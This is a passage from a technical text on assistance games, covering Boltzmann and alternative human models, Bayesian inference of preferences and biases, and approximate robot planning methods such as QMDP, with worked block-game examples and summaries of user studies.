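Many papers use a shorter version, in which a person chooses a whole sequence of actions with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this matches the soft Bellman equation when each action has only one possible outcome, but makes people look risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person can take a sure 3 points or toss a coin for 4 points or nothing. At β = 1, the soft Bellman equation compares the expected values, 3 and 2, and gives the coin toss a probability of 0.27. The shorter version averages $\exp(\text{reward})$ over the possible outcomes, so the 4-point outcome dominates and the coin toss gets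 0.58. This matters in assistance games because a robot's replies can look random to the person working with it.

### Near-duplicate actions

Under goal B, the soft value was high only because there were two good actions. The number of options matters in this way in all Boltzmann models, so the results depend on how finely the options are divided. In the block game, all placements at the side count as one action. If we counted north, east, south and west separately, the literal human would have four ways to place a block at the side and one way to place it on top. Her probability of placing a block at the side would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 under goal B and from 0.88 to 0.97 under goal A, though nothing about her or the task has changed.

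The problem is worse for robot arms and cars, where there is a continuum of possible paths and most of them have close neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(ξ) \propto \frac{\exp(R(ξ))}{\sum_{ξ'} s(ξ, ξ')}$$

Here ξ is a path, $R(ξ)$ is its reward, and $s(ξ, ξ')$ measures how similar two paths are. This similarity is largest for paths with identical features and falls towards zero as the paths become more different. In the block game, the four side placements are identical to one another, so the weight of each drops to a quarter and the probabilities return to 0.5 and 0.88.

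An experiment compared LESS with the Boltzmann formula using 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Everyone chose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same left route and three similar ones on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. Although the second group had only 37 people, its result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from LESS's.

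The correction also changes how much a robot learns from watching someone. If a person's path has many near-copies that would have been just as good, the Boltzmann formula gives that path a low probability, and the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives. But LESS needs a list of the features that make two paths similar, and it did not always help when Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. When the robot learned from a single demonstration and compared it with only a few alternative paths, its conclusions were usually more stable under LESS. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, its conclusions were more stable under the Boltzmann formula.

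### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann formula also treats each mistake as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but for four days she takes route A. Most people would expect her to take route A again on the fifth day. If the robot is sure that she only wants a short walk, however, the Boltzmann formula still predicts route B with high confidence, because, given the state, its prediction doesn't depend on her past actions.

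Their remedy is to apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single choices:

$$p(π) \propto \exp(β\,J(π))$$

where $J(π)$ is the total reward that a policy earns on average. Each person gets one policy from this distribution and keeps it. Good policies are still the most likely, but four days on route A are now evidence for a policy that takes route A. There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the state and a string of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. The random numbers play the part of a person's style. By watching her for a few minutes, the robot can narrow down which numbers fit.

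They compared the models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann predictions were no better than random guessing. The policy distribution had seen no human data before each game started, but it predicted nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of people in the same kitchens. Robots that planned with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human than robots that planned with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, letting these robots remember the human's earlier actions made little difference to how well the robots helped.

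The reward was known in those experiments, but in an assistance game the robot doesn't know it, so four days on route A could mean that the human has a habit or likes the park on the way. The policy distribution allows for both explanations, which is more realistic but makes it harder for the robot to separate habit from preference.

People may also be careless in some situations and careful in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) allows for this by replacing the single β with a function β(s) of the state.

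### Choices under risk

With any β, the Boltzmann formula gives the action with the highest expected value at least as much probability as every other action, so it predicts badly when most people prefer a different one. Kwon and colleagues had people build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. A Boltzmann model must therefore predict that at least half of people choose the unstable tower, but a large majority of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable one.

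In a separate survey, 30 people chose between stopping at a yellow light, which meant returning a rental car late and paying a fine, and driving on, which risked a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average.

Kwon and colleagues model such choices with cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed from experiments on gambles. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before they enter the Boltzmann formula. With one exponent for gains and losses, and for a single possible gain, the changes are

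$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{α} & R \ge 0 \\ -λ(-R)^{α} & R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c})^{1/c}}$$

With α below 1, the step from 0 to 10 points feels bigger than the step from 100 to 110. With λ above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. With $c$ below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

With Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates of α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and, for gains, $c$ = 0.61, prospect theory still predicts the unstable tower. The sure 20 points are worth about 14.0, and the gamble is worth about 0.26 × 60.1, or 15.7. Kwon and colleagues got the better fit by estimating the parameters from the choices themselves. Their model has more parameters than the Boltzmann model, and they warn that it could overfit when data are scarce. Ten people then built towers with the real arm and chose the stable one in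 75% of trials. They finished faster when the robot used the fitted prospect theory model to predict which cup they would reach for, because the robot got in their way less often.

Work from 2026 has extended the idea, so far in simulation. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated users who compare pairs of actions by a robot moving through a crowd, where collisions are rare but serious. One learning program modelled users as caring about expected value, and the other used prospect theory and estimated its parameters. When the users were sensitive to risk, the prospect-theory program learned rewards that led to better choices. When they were not, the expected-value program did better, because the other had unnecessary parameters. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) puts prospect-theory agents into repeated games. These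 agents learn the payoffs of their strategies by trial and error, but choose by distorted value rather than expected value.

### Eight human models compared in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds of human model on the Minecraft house-building game. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. The builder saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint. In half of the sessions the builder worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

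Two of the eight models used no human data and learned to earn reward by building houses alone. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an entropy bonus that makes it approximately a Boltzmann human. The other used AlphaZero, a planning algorithm. Three more models learned to imitate the recorded players, one from sessions played alone, one from sessions played with a helper, and one from both. The last three, called piKL, combined the two approaches by planning for reward with a penalty for deviating from what the imitation model would do.

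The table gives the cross-entropy of each model, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better. The table also lists how much of a house each model had finished after 3, 10 and 20 minutes of building alone.

| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
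| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
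| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as usual, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%. This is impressive in a game with over 20,000 actions, though most of them are unavailable at any given moment. Giving all 20,000 equal probability would score 9.9, and the PPO model did worse than that because it was confident and often wrong. Both reward-based models also built about three times as much as real people in the first three minutes.

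The imitation models predicted single moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors add up and take the model into situations that no player had been in. The piKL models were slightly less accurate but built at a human pace, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the balance between reward and imitation with both accuracy and speed in mind. The combined model built 39% of a house in three minutes with more weight on reward and 21% with more weight on imitation.

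Memory of earlier moves also improved the imitation model's predictions. Without it, the model's cross-entropy for people building alone rose from 1.89 to 2.13. This fits Laidlaw and Dragan's point that a person's earlier actions help to predict her next one, even when the goal is known. The piKL models, however, work without any theory of how the robot learns. They plan as if the other player will do nothing, much like the literal human in the block game.

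Finally, Laidlaw and colleagues used their AssistanceZero algorithm to train one assistant with each of the eight models, and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, both in how much of the house got built and in how few actions the simulated human needed. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

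## Inferring preferences from actions

The probabilities $π(a \mid θ)$ also let the robot reason backwards, from what the human did to what she probably wants. Before she acts, the probability that her preference is θ and that she takes action $a$ is $b(θ)\,π(a \mid θ)$. Once the robot has seen $a$, it drops the cases with other actions and rescales the rest:

$$b'(θ) = \frac{b(θ)\,π(a \mid θ)}{\sum_{θ'} b(θ')\,π(a \mid θ')}$$

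This is Bayes' rule, and the coordinator's update is the special case in which every $π(a \mid θ)$ is 0 or 1. With two goals, observing $a$ multiplies the odds of A against B by $π(a \mid A)/π(a \mid B)$.

Suppose that in the block game the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for goal A, and the human puts her block at the side. A literal human with β = 1 does this with probability 0.88 under A and 0.5 under B, so the new belief in A is

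$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.88}{0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.31$$

The robot still assigns B more than twice the probability of A, so it puts its own block on top. If the human wanted A, the team earns nothing.

A robot reads the human literally if it uses the literal human's probabilities. A pragmatic robot uses the same rule with the probabilities of a pedagogic human, who chooses her block partly to inform the robot. For example, the robot might assume that she expects a partner who starts out undecided and learns from her. Her probabilities of a side block are then 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. The same block now raises the robot's belief in A from 0.2 to 0.65, and the robot replies at the side. Which reading is right depends on how the person actually chooses her block.

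### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

Assuming that the human is more rational hardly helps the literal robot. Its belief in A rises to 0.33 at β = 2 and never passes 1/3, however large β becomes, because a literal human who wants B still puts her block at the side half the time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the general limit. As β grows, a literal human spreads her choices evenly over her best actions and stops taking any others. Suppose she has $k$ best actions under θ and $m$ under the only alternative, and the robot sees an action that is among the best for both. The probabilities of that action approach $1/k$ and $1/m$, so the belief in θ approaches

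$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the prior probability of θ. In the block game, a side block is the only best action under A and one of two under B. With $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, the ceiling is $2b/(1+b)$.

| Prior for A | Belief in A after a side block, β = 1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
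| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

After the human places a side block, the robot's belief in A is $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is its prior. The robot should respond with another side block only if this belief is above one half, which requires $b$ to be above 1/3. Below that prior, the robot completes shape B wherever the human puts her block, even if she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing she can do will correct it.

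With more than two goals, each goal for which the action is among the best gets a weight of $b(θ)$ divided by the number of best actions for that goal. The limiting belief in each goal is its share of the total weight. So a literal robot can never become certain of a goal from one action if that action is also a best action for another goal.

The ceiling applies to one action at a time. If the human could make the same choice repeatedly, each side block would at most double the odds on A. A robot that started at 5% would need at least five side blocks before it favoured A, and the block game ends too soon for that. A pragmatic robot can pass the ceiling in one step, because a pedagogic human who wants B has a reason to prefer one placement.

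### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In the block game, the robot knows that the goal is A or B. If θ could instead be any reward function, many rewards would fit the human's actions equally well, even if she were perfectly rational and the robot watched her forever. Economists, who also infer preferences from choices, call this the identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how both fields deal with it.

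Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of policies. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds $γΦ(s') - Φ(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $Φ$ is any function of the state that is zero once the task is over. In the discounted sum, the added terms cancel except for $-Φ(s_0)$, which no action can change. Shaping also shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

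Suppose a cook is making toast, the discount factor is 0.9, and $Φ$ is 1 when she has bread in her hand and 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 for finished toast then becomes a reward of 0.9 for picking up the bread, nothing for toasting it, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step she keeps holding it. She behaves the same way under both rewards, and a robot that planned with either one would help her equally well.

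Other ambiguities do matter. If every reward is zero, every action is optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour, and a robot that adopted it would have no reason to help. More varied evidence can rule out some wrong answers. Rawat and Rust point to experts who plan over different horizons, whose choices can help separate the reward from the discount factor. Researchers can also add an assumption, such as a known reward for one action.

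Inferred rewards can be useful in practice despite the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The model has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from biases?

The problem gets worse when the human may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including its biases, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

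Suppose someone always puts her block at the side. Here are four explanations:

- She wants A and chooses well.
- She wants nothing in particular and puts blocks at the side regardless.
- She likes the act of putting blocks at the side, whatever shape results.
- She wants the exact opposite of A and always picks the action that is worst for her.

All four predict the same behaviour, so observing it can never change their relative odds under Bayes' rule. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. If a robot assumes nothing about the planner, then for every policy it could follow, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

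Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. Another short addition then produces the second or third explanation on the list from the behaviour, so those explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one possible. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses two signs.

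Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation people would call reasonable is more complicated than these explanations, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and within them. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem.

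This step is also the easiest to attack. The reasonable explanation may be very complicated, but so is human behaviour, and a shorter program that produces the same behaviour may not exist. If people act by applying biased reasoning to goals, the shortest program might work that way too. The argument may also prove too much, because it seems to apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and we could instead propose an empty universe with a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

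However, to help a human, a robot must separate her goals from her mistakes, even though it could predict her perfectly without doing so. It is also far from clear that a brain divides neatly into a planner and a reward. And the objection from physics doesn't resolve the problem of reversed signs. In the block game, a human with reward $-r$ and rationality coefficient $-β$ has exactly the same choice probabilities as one with $r$ and β, because the two minus signs cancel. So simplicity might rule out some implausible explanations, but a robot still needs an assumption about how people choose.

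Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Assistance games already make one by taking β to be positive, which means people tend to do what is better for them. This assumption is mild, but behaviour alone could not confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly hopeful about finding others. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a robot could use.

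### Biases that an observer cannot see

Even a simple bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who learns by trial and error which of several options works best. Suppose an option succeeds with probability $μ$. A biased user recognises a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$, so the option seems to her to succeed with probability $uμ + v(1-μ)$. With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.3$, an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is which.

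Confirmation bias, by contrast, depends on what the user already believes. A user with this bias discounts the failures of an option she trusts. An observer can detect the bias by deliberately making that option fail, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were usually enough to tell the two apart. Biechy and colleagues do not recommend this with real people, who would get frustrated or leave, and they say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They leave open whether prolonged observation without interference could reveal confirmation bias.

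The basic assistance game assumes that the human knows θ and understands the task from the start, so it excludes people who are still learning to act well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study such people in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider one learner whose average reward lost to mistakes shrinks to zero over time, and another who gradually settles into a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward in these settings, and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

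### Inferring preferences and biases together

If the robot knows which biases a person might have, it can treat them as one more unknown. Let φ describe the bias. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and φ, and updates it as before:

$$b'(θ,φ) \propto b(θ,φ)\,π(a \mid θ,φ)$$

The robot sums over φ to get its belief in θ alone. In the block game, suppose the prior for A is 0.2 and the literal human is equally likely to be careful (β = 2) or distracted (β = 0). A side block then raises the robot's belief in A to only 0.27, compared with 0.33 if the robot knew she was careful. It also raises the probability that she is careful from 0.5 to 0.54.

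*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) presents an assistant that infers a user's preferences while advising her. The assistant suggests actions and models the user as making two Boltzmann choices: she picks the best action she can think of, then decides whether to switch to the suggested one. A refusal is ambiguous. Someone planning a day out might reject a museum because she dislikes its subject or because she won't consider anything far from her current route. If she accepts a similar museum nearby, distance becomes the more likely explanation.

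One of their experiments used this kind of trip planning. Simulated users chose from 100 places to visit, and about half of them refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. They compared the assistant with programs that worked out the user's preferences and then did some or all of the planning for her. After 18 interactions, the trips planned with the assistant's advice were significantly better than those from any of these programs. Versions of the assistant that assumed everybody had this bias, or that nobody did, also did worse.

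In the other experiment, users managed the stock of a small business and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. They earned an average of 123.7 on their own and 185.5 with advice from an assistant that wasn't told the reward. This was close to the 187.6 earned by a program that was given the true reward and made every decision. A program that watched the user for a while and then took over earned 165.6.

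These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because De Peuter and Kaski gave the assistant a short list of possible biases and a model of how they affect choices, which is a strong normative assumption. The simulated users followed the same model. Real people might have biases missing from the list, and the experiments did not test that case.

### How the robot's policy affects what it learns

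The robot's own behaviour affects what the human's actions reveal, because it changes which actions are worth taking. Suppose the robot in the block game commits to putting its block at the side, and the human knows this. She then has a reason to avoid the side if she wants B, so if she puts her block there, that is strong evidence for A. If the robot commits to the top instead, the side is her better choice by the same margin under both goals, so choosing it gives no evidence about which goal she has. She isn't trying to teach the robot in either case. The robot has already committed, so it can't use the information in this round, but it could use it in the next one.

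Büning, George and Dimitrakakis develop this idea in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, where they treat the robot as the designer of the human's environment. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds. If the robot controls the doors in a maze, for example, each policy gives the human a different maze, and her route shows something about where she wants to go.

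Suppose the robot's policies could give the human's actions any effects, and she always responds optimally. Then for every reward there is a policy under which her response identifies that reward, up to scale and an added constant. The right policy depends on the reward, so the robot can't pick it in advance, but it can use such a policy to check a guess in a single episode.

Few robots have that much power over their surroundings, so Büning and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm. The robot keeps track of all the rewards that fit every human response so far. It picks one of them, plays the best policy for that reward, and watches what the human does. Nothing is lost if this guess leads to a good joint policy, and if it leads to a bad one, the human's response may rule it out. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero as long as the human's response can rule out every guess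 that would lead to a bad joint policy.

One test of the approach used a simulated seven-by-seven maze with three hidden rewards. At each step, the robot could unlock two of the four doors around a cart, and the human moved the cart. After a few episodes, a robot that kept changing its policy lost much less reward than one that learned only from the human's response to its first policy. The advantage remained when the human made Boltzmann errors and the robot had to infer β along with the reward. More observations in the same maze helped somewhat, but observations in new mazes helped more.

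### Preferences that the human forgot to show

All of this assumes that the human's actions reflect everything she cares about. But a person who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping it away from her laptop and forget to keep it away from people. If the robot assumes that she paid equal attention to everything, it may conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee passing close to someone's face.

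In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature of the task its own rationality coefficient. A coefficient of zero means that the person's demonstrations contain no information about that feature. The robot uses a method from earlier work to detect which features she neglected. It then keeps what it learned about the features she attended to, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. Next, it shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers. Its remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so its questions are mostly about those.

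In simulations with two kitchen and desk scenes, starting from the repaired belief produced rewards that scored 13% better after five questions than starting from the uncorrected belief, as the standard method does. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people. The robot recovered their assigned reward more accurately when it used the repaired belief, and also when it told them which feature it was unsure about. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer to have them, and some wanted to weigh all the features at once. The simulations gave some support for weighing them all. When the simulated human judged only the neglected feature, the robot learned about it quickly but not how to balance it against the others,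 and in some settings its performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

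## The robot's best response to a given model of the human

A player's best response is the policy with the highest expected reward given a fixed policy for the other player. Once the robot has a model of how the human chooses and takes it as fixed, it can treat her as part of the environment. She reaches for a tomato with some probability, just as the stove heats the soup with some probability. Unlike the stove's behaviour, hers depends on θ, so the robot can learn about θ by observing her.

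Finding the best response is an ordinary POMDP, with θ hidden and the human's actions as observations. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP. If both players move at the same time, its Bellman equation is

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a^R} \sum_{θ} b(θ) \sum_{a^H} π(a^H \mid s,θ)\Big[ r(s,a^H,a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V(s',b_{a^H})\Big]$$

where $b_{a^H}$ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken her action into account. The coordinator's equation also had a maximum over the human's rules, which has gone. With ten possible preferences and four human actions, the coordinator had over a million rules to consider at every step. The robot now searches only through its own actions. If the human moves first, the robot picks a separate reply to each of her actions, so the maximum moves inside the sum over $a^H$.

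Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a human who first demonstrates the task as an expert would, ignoring the robot, and then leaves the robot to work alone.

### The value curve of the block game

Suppose the human in the block game is literal and fully rational (β is infinite), so she puts her block at the side every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that she wants A.

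She puts her block on top with probability $(1-b)/2$. The goal must then be B, and the robot replies at the side and earns 2, so this case contributes $1-b$ to the expected total. If she puts her block at the side, there are two possibilities: she wants A, with probability $b$, or she wants B and happened to choose the side, with probability $(1-b)/2$. A reply at the side earns 2 only in the first case and contributes $2b$. A reply on top earns 2 only in the second and contributes $1-b$. The robot takes the larger, so

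$$V(b) = (1-b) + \max(2b,\ 1-b) = \max\big(1+b,\ 2(1-b)\big)$$

| Belief in A | Best reply to a side block | Team value | Shortfall from the oracle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | top | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | either | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | side | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | side | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | side | 2 | 0 |

The curve is a lopsided V. Its lowest point is 4/3, at $b = 1/3$, the starting belief at which a side block leaves the robot undecided. The coordinator earned 2 at every belief, so the whole shortfall arises because the human doesn't use the top block to signal B.

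### What information is worth

Each arm of the V-shaped graph corresponds to one plan. "Always reply at the side" yields 2 under A and an average of 1 under B, so its expected value is $1+b$. "Complete shape B" yields 0 under A and 2 under B, so its expected value is $2(1-b)$. The value of any fixed plan is a belief-weighted average, so it is a straight line in $b$. The robot uses the best plan at each belief, so $V$ is the maximum of these lines. This makes $V$ convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The same argument applies to longer tasks, which have more plans and preferences.

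Information has value because the value function is convex. Suppose the robot's belief in A starts at 1/3, the worst belief, where the value is 1.33, and the robot gets a hint before the human moves. With probability 1/3 the hint raises the belief to 0.8, and with probability 2/3 it lowers it to 0.1. The average of the new beliefs is still 1/3, as Bayes' rule requires. The value is 1.8 in both cases, so the hint raises the expected reward by 0.47. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several beliefs is never less than its value at the average belief, so a free hint can't lower the expected reward.

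Information raises the robot's expected value only if it could change what the robot does. If the robot's belief starts at 0.6 and a hint moves it to 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, the value becomes 1.4 or 1.8. The average is 1.6, the same as without the hint. The hint reduces the robot's uncertainty by about 0.12 bits on average, but the robot would reply at the side in either case.

This argument holds only if the human's policy does not depend on the robot's belief. If her policy changes with that belief, the value of a plan need not be linear in it.

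### When to ask

Suppose the robot can also ask the human which goal she wants. She answers truthfully, but the interruption subtracts 0.3 points. Before that subtraction, an answer received before she places her block raises the value to 2, an increase of $2 - V(b)$. This increase is $2b$ for beliefs below 1/3 and $1-b$ above. Asking at the start is therefore better than never asking when the belief is between 0.15 and 0.7. At a belief of one half, it gives a value of 1.7 instead of 1.5.

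The robot can do better still by waiting for her to place her block. A quarter of the time, she puts it on top, which reveals B without a question. Otherwise the robot asks before it replies. It therefore asks only three times in four, so the average penalty for asking is 0.225 and the expected total rises to 1.775. This behavior follows from the Bellman equation, as did the kitchen robot's decision to wait before adding a tomato, so nobody has to program a rule about when to ask questions.

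Many systems first learn a reward function from human feedback, then optimise it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that this approach amounts to an assistance game with two phases, in which all communication comes first and the robot then acts on what it has learned. A robot that can learn while it acts has more options. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the human wants, and she is busy elsewhere. It can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when she is available. It can also skip questions whose answers wouldn't affect the pie, and learn from what she does in the kitchen as well as from what she says. Planning is harder, however, because every action may now affect both the pie and the robot's belief about what she wants.

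### Planning for the average reward

In the second of these phases, when the robot has nothing more to learn, planning becomes much simpler. The belief $b$ stays fixed and the robot's actions cannot depend on θ, so we can take the average over θ inside the sum of rewards:

$$\sum_θ b(θ)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t γ^t\, r(s_t,a_t;θ)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t γ^t\, \bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar r(s,a) = \sum_θ b(θ)\,r(s,a;θ)$$

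The robot can therefore replace its uncertain reward with the average reward $\bar r$ and solve an ordinary MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for robots that act alone after a demonstration. In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. She can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, so it should act as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15.

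The shortcut of averaging rewards with the robot's starting belief fails when the robot will receive more evidence. In the block game with $b = 0.4$, a robot that uses the shortcut considers B more likely, so it responds to a side block by placing a block on top. It earns 1.2 on average, while a robot that updates its belief before responding earns 1.4. A robot that uses the shortcut also never asks a question that carries a penalty, because it counts the penalty but not the value of the answer.

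### Assuming that everything will soon be clear

A popular approximation makes the opposite assumption, that the robot will know θ after its next action. It first solves the problem separately for every θ, as if θ were known, and then averages the results:

$$Q(s,b,a^R) = \sum_{θ} b(θ)\, Q_θ(s,a^R)$$

Here $Q_θ(s,a^R)$ is the value of taking action $a^R$ now and acting optimally for θ from then on. The method is called QMDP (because it uses the Q-values of MDPs) or hindsight optimisation. It requires solving one MDP per preference, which is far easier than solving a POMDP.

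QMDP overestimates the value of a situation because the real robot may stay uncertain for longer than QMDP assumes. The average-reward method underestimates it. In the block game with $b = 0.2$, the true value is 1.6. The QMDP estimate before the human moves is 2, while a robot that had to choose its reply without seeing the human's block could earn 1.2.

The optimism also removes any reason for the robot to give up reward for information. With $b = 0.5$ and a penalty of 0.3 for asking a question, QMDP assigns a value of 1.7 to asking before the human moves and 2 to staying quiet, because it assumes the robot will know the goal by its next turn either way. The robot would stay quiet even if the penalty were almost zero. The robot can also get stuck. If it could pause after a side block, it would do so repeatedly, because QMDP always assumes the goal will be known at the next step.

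In some tasks, the robot learns everything at once, but only after a delay. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses a "delayed specification" game, in which the robot learns the true reward function after some time $t$ and can learn nothing about it before then. Until then, the robot should collect average reward while staying able to do well under many possible reward functions. In the kitchen, it could safely start with meat but not with a tomato. QMDP is exact when the delay is a single step.

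### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani et al., 2015) uses QMDP to help people steer a robot arm with two joysticks. The robot doesn't know which object the person wants to pick up. It infers this from the joystick movements with a Boltzmann-type model, then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the objects. If moving forward brings the hand closer to every object, the robot can help before it has any idea which one the person wants.

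The inference uses only the person's inputs and ignores where the arm goes. Otherwise the robot could drift towards a cup, treat its own drift as evidence that the person wants the cup, and become more confident without any new information.

Ten people with robotics experience, none of whom knew the system, each used a robot to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They tried both QMDP and a more common, simpler method, which predicts the single most likely object and helps more as it becomes more confident. With QMDP, they finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021), but they did not like it more. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use QMDP at 4.1 and the simpler method at 4.9. When asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 for the simpler method to 7 for QMDP, they averaged 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant,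 and the sample was small.

People felt less in control with QMDP, and one complained that the arm seemed to have a mind of its own. The cost function included a penalty for departing from the person's command, but it may have been too small for some users. The robot was uncertain only about which object they wanted. It could not learn how much they valued being in charge, because that was not part of θ. Some of the people who liked QMDP let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only when it headed for the wrong object. The model did not allow for this either, since it assumed people steer as if they had no help.

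### How hard the problem is, and how well simple helpers do

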